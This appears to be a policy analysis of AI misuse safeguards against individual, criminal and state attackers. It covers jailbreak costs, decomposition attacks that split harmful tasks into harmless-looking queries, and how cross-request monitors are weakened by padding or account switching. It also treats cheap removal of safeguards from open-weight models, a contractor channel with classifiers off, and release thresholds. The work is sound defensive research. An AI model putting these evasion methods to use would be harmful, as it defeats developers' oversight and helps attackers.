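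This is a sensible way to test bans without guessing at black-market prices, though Clymer and colleagues give no measurements from a real service. The method also treats every consequence as a delay, which describes a ban better than an arrest. The threat of arrest may deter even an individual who has the time and money to continue, while a state programme with legal protection at home can mostly ignore it.

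### Watching many requests at once

A sampling-based attack looks much more suspicious as a whole than in any single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives Best-of-N jailbreaking as an example of an attack that becomes visible only across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has therefore kept prompts and answers for 30 days on Fable, Mythos and any later models it considers similarly capable. It already retained data from consumer accounts, so the change affected businesses whose contracts had let them leave no records, including those that use Claude through other companies' cloud services. The chikungunya researchers described earlier had used this kind of cloud service.

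The rule is part of a strategy that accepts some successful attacks. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic said that it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks "sufficiently slow and costly" that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Slowing an attack helps only if someone is monitoring, since an attack that takes weeks gives them more chances to notice it. But an attacker who needs only one answer may get it before anyone notices. An attacker can also spread attempts over many months, so that a 30-day record holds only some of them.

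An attacker who never sends a suspicious message is harder to guard against. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested attackers who had a weak open-weight model that would do anything asked and access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model split the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answered them, and the weak model combined the answers.

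Ordinary safety benchmarks are unsuitable for this test because the weak model can often solve them alone. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept 50 on biology that met three conditions: weak models usually got them wrong, a well-protected model refused them, and several strong models without such refusals gave the same answer. Each attack could call the strong model 12 times per question.

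| Strong model | Asked directly | Best conventional jailbreak | Split into harmless-looking requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |

The percentages are the share of questions answered correctly. GPT-5 is the most worrying case, because it resisted jailbreaks best and splitting the task still got past it. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing accounts for some of the success. The answers counted as correct were those the strong models agreed on, and experts had not confirmed them. The gains on a companion set of cybersecurity questions were smaller, and these models are now old. But the attack doesn't require a large budget, and 12 harmless-looking calls would rarely trigger a ban.

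Brown and colleagues then measured how well monitors detected the split requests. Their score is the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard classifier that read one prompt at a time scored 0.60 on split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised those scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

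The best monitor of split requests kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and gave them to a larger model to judge together. This raised the larger model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping only the most recent prompts worked badly because attackers could displace the harmful ones with harmless questions. Adding such questions still caused many more false alarms with the better method.

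Because attackers are rare, even a monitor with a score of 0.86 can flag far more harmless users than attackers. If the suspicion scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless users would catch about 21% of attackers. Among a million users with 100 attackers, it would flag about 10,000 harmless users and 21 attackers. Such a flag can justify a closer look but not an automatic ban.

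This approach also depends on the developer knowing which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that switching costs money and can itself look unusual. Monitoring is therefore more useful when identity checks make accounts hard to replace. A well-funded operation can split its questions among many accounts so that each account's history looks innocent, unless the developer links them.

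### How long a jailbreak stays useful

Patching raises the cost of projects that need access to a model for a long time. Suppose each new jailbreak costs $14,200 to find, the minimum FAR.AI estimated for the models it couldn't break, and an attacker needs access for 60 days. If the developer takes 30 days to notice and fix each jailbreak, the attacker needs two, for $28,400. If the developer takes one day, the attacker needs 60, for $852,000. On RAND's scale, that is most of a crime syndicate's budget but less than a tenth of the budget of a standard state operation.

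The calculation assumes that the developer finds out about the jailbreak, which is much less likely if one group keeps it secret. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. These purchases take cheap jailbreaks away from novices but don't affect those a state has found for itself.

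Patching a jailbreak can take weeks and inconvenience users. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic trained the classifier in the weeks after the US government's order of June 12 and announced it on June 30. All the other models Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration, so users had more harmless requests flagged to block a jailbreak that offered attackers little.

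Developers therefore need to decide which jailbreaks deserve an urgent patch. Anthropic has proposed a scale from 0 to 4 that combines what a jailbreak lets attackers do, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. The first outline of the scale gave a jailbreak a low score for ease of use if it needed skilled prompting and many retries. Skilled prompting is a real obstacle, but software can retry for pennies, so counting retries as human effort would underrate sampling-based attacks.

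### What legitimate users pay

False alarms have become rarer, but the published rates measure different things. The 0.05% rate for the 2026 classifiers is per request and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. For Fable 5, Anthropic said that safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is a ceiling on disruption rather than a false-alarm rate. The unit also matters, because a 0.05% chance per request would affect about 5% of sessions with 100 requests.

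When Fable 5's classifiers step in, the user gets an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead of a refusal. This makes a mistaken intervention less harmful, but averages don't show which users are most affected. At launch, Anthropic deliberately sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, so a biologist could lose Fable's help for most of a working day while an accountant noticed nothing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that newer safeguards step in 85% less often on harmless questions about basic biology and medicine, and that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Part of the drop in cybersecurity interventions comes from a policy change that allows searches for software flaws, not only from more accurate detection. Research questions in the life sciences still go to a weaker model.

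The 30-day retention rule was a problem for banks, hospitals and law firms, which often can't let a supplier keep confidential data, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default in November 2026. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention while they wait for a new system.

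Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes that system. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software searches them for misuse, and alerts go to the customer's staff. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August. This approach seems well suited to stolen credentials, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It would work poorly if the customer were the attacker, so its safety depends heavily on which organisations are eligible. Anthropic's live classifiers still check traffic from customers who use the models without retention.

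Identity checks can also exclude legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues suggest login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, which would be little help to most people abroad. Refugees without papers and dissidents who need to stay anonymous could lose access to a model, while a foreign intelligence service can still reach it with forged documents. Restrictions can also shut out more people than they target. In June, the government's order required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, it cut off everyone until July 1.

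In the table, E marks judgements based on tests or recorded cases and R marks those based on reasoning.

| Safeguard | Individuals | Criminal groups | State programmes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | Stops most plain requests but few persistent attackers (E) | Little effect (R) | Little effect (R) |
| Classifiers | Strong; bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours (E) | A delay; experts with automated tools broke an intermediate version (E) | Weak outside their intended scope; they barely hindered two toxin projects with state links (E) |
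| Account bans | Strong unless replacement accounts are cheap (R) | A modest extra cost (R) | Weak; a large company's operators switched to new accounts (E, by analogy) |
| Identity checks | Strong against anyone with only one identity (R) | Moderate; the group needs borrowed or stolen identities (R) | Weak; a state can issue its own documents (R) |
| Monitoring across requests | Better than checking single prompts, but harmless questions weaken it (E) | Has caught campaigns, though after break-ins (E) | Has caught an espionage group, also after break-ins (E) |
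| Fast patching | Strong against jailbreaks that people share (R) | Makes long projects expensive (R) | Weak against jailbreaks kept secret (R) |

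## What if an attacker avoids the safeguards altogether?

An attacker who needs an answer will get it wherever it costs least, so if two models can supply it, only the cost of breaking the cheaper one matters. Making Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break wouldn't slow down anyone who is satisfied with answers from Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI found far cheaper to jailbreak. Fable's safeguards only hinder attackers who need something that less protected models can't do.

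Individuals and small groups can switch to a less protected commercial model or an open-weight one, or find a channel where the safeguards are off. States can also steal a model, copy it through mass queries or build their own.

### Switching models

Switching to an open-weight model takes very little effort. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small comparison by a researcher who was tired of refusals. The question was about a method for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered in under four minutes for five cents. A molecular biologist graded that answer at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. The comparison shows that strict safeguards give legitimate users as well as attackers a reason to leave, but it used one harmless question and one grader,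 so it doesn't show how open models handle dangerous requests.

Tests with harmful requests had similar results. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with Zhipu, but government testers got similar results with other open models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that when UK and US government institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, its safeguards didn't block offensive hacking at all.

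### How far behind are open models?

The protection that a commercial model's safeguards provide therefore depends on how much better the model is than the best open-weight model. In the latest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available commercial model had first reached each leading open model's score on a general index of ability. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

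The gap depends partly on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, but the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap also depends on the skill. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Measured by | When | Ability | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
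| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | 3 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its figures the gap has narrowed. Barry's higher figure for October doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the tests differ and frontier models had improved sharply in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. None of these measurements covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other fields.

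Open models can also be much cheaper to run, which matters to anyone who needs many attempts. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro got less far through the network than the other three models.

For a patient attacker, the gap puts a ceiling on how long safeguards can hold up a project:

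delay = the shorter of (time to get past the safeguards) and (time until an equally capable unprotected model appears)

Suppose an attack takes two months with an unprotected model and the safeguards take five months to evade. Under Clymer and colleagues' method, the attacker would need seven months, the sum of the two. But if an equally good open model comes out after three months, the attacker can wait for it and finish after five months in total. Making the safeguards harder to evade would then not delay the attack any further.

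A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them. AISI describes the gap as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses. But a fix can show attackers where the weakness was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. In biology, three to seven months is probably too short to do much, since new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take longer.

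### Why bans and patches don't reach open models

Bans, classifiers and patches all depend on requests passing through the developer's computers. When someone runs a downloaded copy of the model elsewhere, the developer never sees the requests and can't update or withdraw the copy.

Many people use open models through hosting companies, which could check requests and ban customers. That may stop some novices, but an attacker can choose a host that doesn't check requests, or can rent computers and run the model privately. Attackers can run smaller models on their own computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with frontier models' performance within a year.

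### Removing the knowledge before training

Developers of open models have one safeguard that doesn't depend on watching the user. They can filter dangerous material out of the data before pretraining, the main stage of training, so that the model never learns it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well this works. AISI, where several of them work, published the study in October.

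Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, then compared their predictions for viral and other proteins.

Filtering out viral proteins limited the models' progress on viruses with almost no effect on other proteins. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral mutations, measured as the correlation between their predictions and laboratory results. Models trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, both kinds improved by almost the same amount (0.232 and 0.231). The filter therefore prevented about two thirds of the improvement on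 viral mutations, and its effect grew with the size of the model.

The filtering was also cheap to undo. The team continued training the filtered models on the missing sequences, a process called fine-tuning, until they matched the unfiltered ones. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100, a standard AI chip, and cost $47 to $79. Even an amateur on RAND's scale can afford that. AISI's summary, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

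*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that language models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a fine-tuning run costs about $50. Undoing filtering takes far more computing than undoing refusal training, but almost anyone can afford either for models of these sizes.

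The cost might become an obstacle for much larger models. It rose three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, roughly in proportion to model size. If that trend continued, restoring a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost $47,000 to $79,000, which is too much for attackers in RAND's two lowest tiers but which a crime syndicate could easily afford. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a thousandfold from only two model sizes.

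Besides money, the attacker needs the missing data and enough skill to fine-tune a model, and the dollar figures include neither. Protein sequences are mostly public, but text on other dangerous subjects may be harder to collect. The filtered models learned little about the missing virus families from the families left in the data, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well. A filter may therefore stop a novice who downloads a model and asks it questions, while a graduate student who trains models could undo its effect in a day. The study measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how such scores translate into the ability to do harm.

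### A channel with the classifiers off

An attacker may not have to switch away from a well-protected model if some of its users are exempt from the safeguards. Anthropic found such a gap in its own service and disclosed it in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). AI companies pay large numbers of contractors to talk to their models and rate the answers, which serve as training data. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any of these conversations. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

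The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have avoided the classifiers by getting a job with one of these vendors, most easily as a red-teamer, who tests a model by trying to get harmful answers out of it.

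Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 red-teaming conversations chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably didn't raise the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

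That conclusion is plausible, but the review was weakest for red-teamers' conversations, where an attacker would most likely have been. Someone hired as a red-teamer would have had a good excuse for asking about biological weapons, and staff read only a small share of those conversations. If five of the 378 conversations had come from a real attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two thirds of the time. The search also looked for harmful content, so it could have missed an attacker who split a project into harmless-looking questions.

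The Next Web describes another incident on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content. After an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed the problem and closed the route the same day. It now thinks it more likely that there are other undiscovered gaps. Jailbreak tests can't find such gaps because they attack the classifiers without checking which traffic the classifiers cover.

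### How states can get a model

A state that steals a model's weights can use them as if the developer had released them. An attacker can also copy a model by querying it many times, as in the distillation campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba. This requires no break-in but produces a less faithful copy. Because the copy learns from the original's answers, safeguards that block dangerous answers also keep them out of the copy's training data. A state that copied a model this way would need its own specialists to supply that dangerous information.

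Building a model costs the most but avoids the other developer entirely, and stolen research ideas make it cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a state that stole two years' worth of ideas would need an eighth of the computing it would need without them.

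Coding agents may also make it easier to rebuild specialised models. Some developers of biological AI tools publish a paper but keep the tool closed, partly to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, restricting access to the original protects much less, and attackers other than states could benefit too.

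### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights sets out five levels of security against theft, one for each of its five attacker tiers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the levels to research ideas. The last column of the table gives examples of what the levels would require for protecting those ideas.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of protection for research ideas |
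| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | amateurs | basic security |
| 2 | professional opportunists | normal good practice in the industry |
| 3 | crime syndicates and insiders | programmes to detect disloyal staff, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel and communication |
| 5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | stricter versions of these, with complete knowledge confined to fewer people |

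A company can reach the first three levels and still work much like other companies, but the top two would change how its researchers do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some of the measures in those top two levels may be impossible without government help. They advise companies that might one day need these levels to start planning now, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years.

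Weights and ideas don't need the same level of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that chooses level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. This may be sensible against a state with few AI chips, which couldn't do much with the ideas, but a state with plenty of chips could steal them and train its own model.

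None of the five levels stops a state from using the model as an ordinary customer. Level 5 prevents theft of the weights, but a government scientist can still use the model through a subscription.

### Who should defend against states?

If a private company can't reach the top levels alone, somebody has to decide how much of the job belongs to the government. Deterrence is a job for governments, and ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis which holds that society can block a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but mostly has to deter a state programme.

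US nuclear regulators drew such a line decades ago. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that the operator of a nuclear power plant must be able to withstand. It covers vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and a trained and armed group that may have help from an insider, but details such as the number of attackers are secret. The NRC sets the threat at what a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against.

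Another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts operators from having to protect specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States. It dates from 1967, after an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida argued that the plant needed protection against an attack from Cuba. The reasoning was that defending the country against its enemies is the job of the armed forces and security agencies. Operators don't have to prepare for an attack by an air force, though measures against the design basis threat still give a plant some protection against a state.

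The comparison with reactors works best for the theft of weights. Both are kept in known buildings with a limited staff, and a regulator could require the company to withstand a defined class of attacker, such as RAND's third tier. The government could supply what the company lacks against stronger attackers, including vetting, warnings from intelligence agencies and help with shielded facilities.

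Even there, the exemption fits badly, because it depends on who the attacker is. It isn't limited to states, since the wording covers an enemy "whether a foreign government or other person". But there is little doubt about who is responsible for an air raid, while investigators may need months to trace a computer break-in, if they can trace it at all. An exemption for state attacks would give a company a reason to blame every theft on a state. A rule for AI companies would work better if it were based on the attacker's capability, as RAND's tiers and the design basis threat are, rather than the attacker's identity.

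The government also protects reactors and AI models very differently. A state that bombs a reactor has to get past the armed forces and risks war, whereas stealing a model carries much less risk, and the top cyber nations can try it often. Excusing a company from defending against state attacks makes sense only if the government takes on that defense.

The analogy mostly fails for misuse through the online service. A nuclear plant can keep strangers out, but an AI company sells access to strangers all over the world, and its customers can include a foreign programme. Only the company is placed to notice, because it handles the requests. To take over that defence, the government would have to read the traffic of millions of customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Exempting the company would therefore leave nobody watching for this misuse, although the government could still tell the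 company which institutions and front companies to look for.

The nuclear rules also cover every licensed American reactor, so an attacker can't choose an exempt one. A US rule for AI companies wouldn't bind foreign developers or affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It could make American models harder to steal or misuse, but an attacker could still choose a different model.

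## What follows for releasing a frontier model?

A developer can patch a hosted model after launch, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded or answers that an attacker already has. It therefore has to judge before launch which attackers the model could help and whether the safeguards would stop them. The largest developers have published frameworks for this decision that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Many of these thresholds describe a particular kind of attacker.

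### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, produce and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold covers novel weapons, and Anthropic has changed its description of the attacker twice.

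In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold covering substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. Since May 26, the threshold has applied to models that can replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon that would otherwise require one of the world's few leading specialists. Footnotes suggest that such a team would have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists.

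Anthropic describes the May change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. But it could exclude some models that the February wording covered and include others that it didn't. A model that significantly helps a team of experts could reach the February threshold, but might not reach the May one if the team still had to recruit a leading specialist. The May wording also lowers the potential damage required, from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable with it.

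The new wording took effect two weeks before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Judging Mythos 5 under both the old and new wording would be a simple way to find out whether the change mattered.

That judgement also depends on very few people. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of a later model, the tests that rely on human judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a quarter of all qualified experts would conclude that a model had crossed the threshold, a panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time.

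If a model crosses the higher threshold, Anthropic commits only to extending protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to more kinds of request. It doesn't promise safeguards that would stop the team described in the higher threshold. Its policy also recommends that developers make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could reliably jailbreak a model or misuse stolen weights. That would probably take security close to the fourth of RAND's five levels, and Anthropic says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

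Earlier versions of the policy treated more of these measures as commitments and implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that admitting the constraints is better than making promises the company wouldn't keep. That seems right, but it leaves no commitment that matches the stronger attacker. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from novel weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from known ones as "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, the only current safeguard in its summary was monitoring the models' capabilities.

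### Thresholds for hacking

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds of six member companies. Two are common: a model helping people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model carrying out a whole attack without human help. The frameworks generally have no threshold for helping highly skilled, well-funded groups. The Forum acknowledges that these groups may be capable of the greatest harm, but suggests that they may gain less from the models at first.

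The table shows some of the thresholds as they stood in January 2026.

| Company and threshold | What the model can do | Attacker described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | help find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Microsoft, Critical | help find and exploit major flaws, or help develop new strategies against hardened targets | low-skilled in the first case, expert and well-resourced in the second |
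| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | none |
| OpenAI, High | automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | none |
| OpenAI, Critical | exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | none |

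Google DeepMind's threshold is based on expected harm, so in principle it covers every tier of attacker. A small gain for thousands of novices could count as much as a large gain for one state. But the threshold doesn't quantify "severe", and applying it requires estimating how many people would attack and how much damage they would do. OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, which are easier to test, but they don't show which attackers would benefit.

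OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical rule is already relevant because OpenAI, which rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, later announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in a newer model. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; manipulation; and loss of control.

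Anthropic's policy no longer has a category for hacking. The Forum's comparison includes one from an older version, but Anthropic removed it eleven days after the comparison came out. Williams and Freund note that hacking had never been a formal threshold, only an ability under "active assessment", and guess that Anthropic thinks it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But in June, Anthropic's best models went offline because of a dispute about hacking.

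### One model, two releases

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a group of companies that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9, it launched the successor in two forms with the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to everyone with the classifiers described earlier, and gave Glasswing members Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

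Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. Separating permissions this way limits the damage from a bad decision or a stolen account, because someone who breaks into a biologist's account doesn't also get a hacking tool.

Anthropic's launch evidence for Fable 5 included the 1,000-hour bounty programme that found no universal jailbreak. Other outside testers also found no universal jailbreak that worked on long tasks. One partner sent single harmful requests about hacking, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In an internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete each short hacking task and could start again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier models, although some of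 the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

AISI's early progress towards a universal jailbreak deserves substantial weight even though its session was brief, because a specialist government team is the closest of these testers to a well-resourced attacker. The bounty and the public techniques are better evidence about individual attackers.

Anthropic blocked nearly all biology requests from reaching Fable 5, even though it had judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain chemical and biological weapons programmes. Anthropic therefore took account of attackers against whom its policy did not yet require additional protection.

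### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic responded by blocking everyone's access to both models.

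The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details, and the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood that the technique essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic later traced the order to the report by Amazon researchers described earlier.

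Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the same recall standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testers found both the original and the improved safeguards extraordinarily strong.

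Most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in returning quickly. Even so, the jailbreak doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Vetted users of Mythos 5 already had the cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government may have worried about foreigners having the underlying abilities at all. If so, a better classifier on Fable 5 would have addressed only part of its concern.

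Nationality is also a poor guide to how dangerous a user is. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital's security team. Even so, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to assess whether they need controls based on nationality.

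Access returned in stages. On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its American and foreign partners.

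By then, Anthropic had added a classifier against the reported technique. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for tests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI has its own trusted access programme for cybersecurity work. Asking a developer to start with a limited release is less disruptive than a recall, because customers haven't yet built their work around the model.

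### Four ways to release a model

A developer can publish a model's weights, offer the model to everyone with safeguards, give it only to vetted users, or keep it in-house. The table shows how each tier of attacker could still misuse the model, based on reasoning and the cases described earlier.

| Release | Individuals | Criminal groups | State programmes | What the developer can still change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
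| Open weights | can cheaply remove the safeguards | the same, with money for retraining | the same, and can build on the model | nothing in copies that people have downloaded |
| General release with safeguards | mainly by using a jailbreak that somebody has shared | by finding or buying a jailbreak | by finding a jailbreak and keeping it secret | safeguards, accounts and access |
| Vetted users only | as an insider or with a stolen account | by stealing an account or bribing a user | by planting staff or hacking a vetted organisation | who has access, and to which abilities |
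| No release | as an employee or contractor | through an insider, or by theft if security is weak | by stealing the weights | internal access and security |

Keeping a model in-house denies access to ordinary customers but doesn't close every route to misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has an internal model, called Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release. Such a model still needs strong security and limits on staff access, and Anthropic's contractor platforms have shown how internal access can bypass the usual checks.

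Vetted access reaches far fewer people but gives each of them a less restricted model. Anthropic said the June order affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose a general release reaches 300 million people, one in 100,000 wants to misuse the model, and 1% of those get past the safeguards. That makes 3,000 would-be attackers, of whom 30 succeed. Suppose the developer also gives 50,000 vetted people a version without safeguards. If vetting screens out no attackers, that group contains 0.5 attackers on average, and any attacker in it succeeds.

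With these invented numbers, the second release adds less than 2% to the number of successful attackers. The vetted group would need 3 million people to carry as much risk as the general release, or 30 million if vetting kept out nine in ten attackers.

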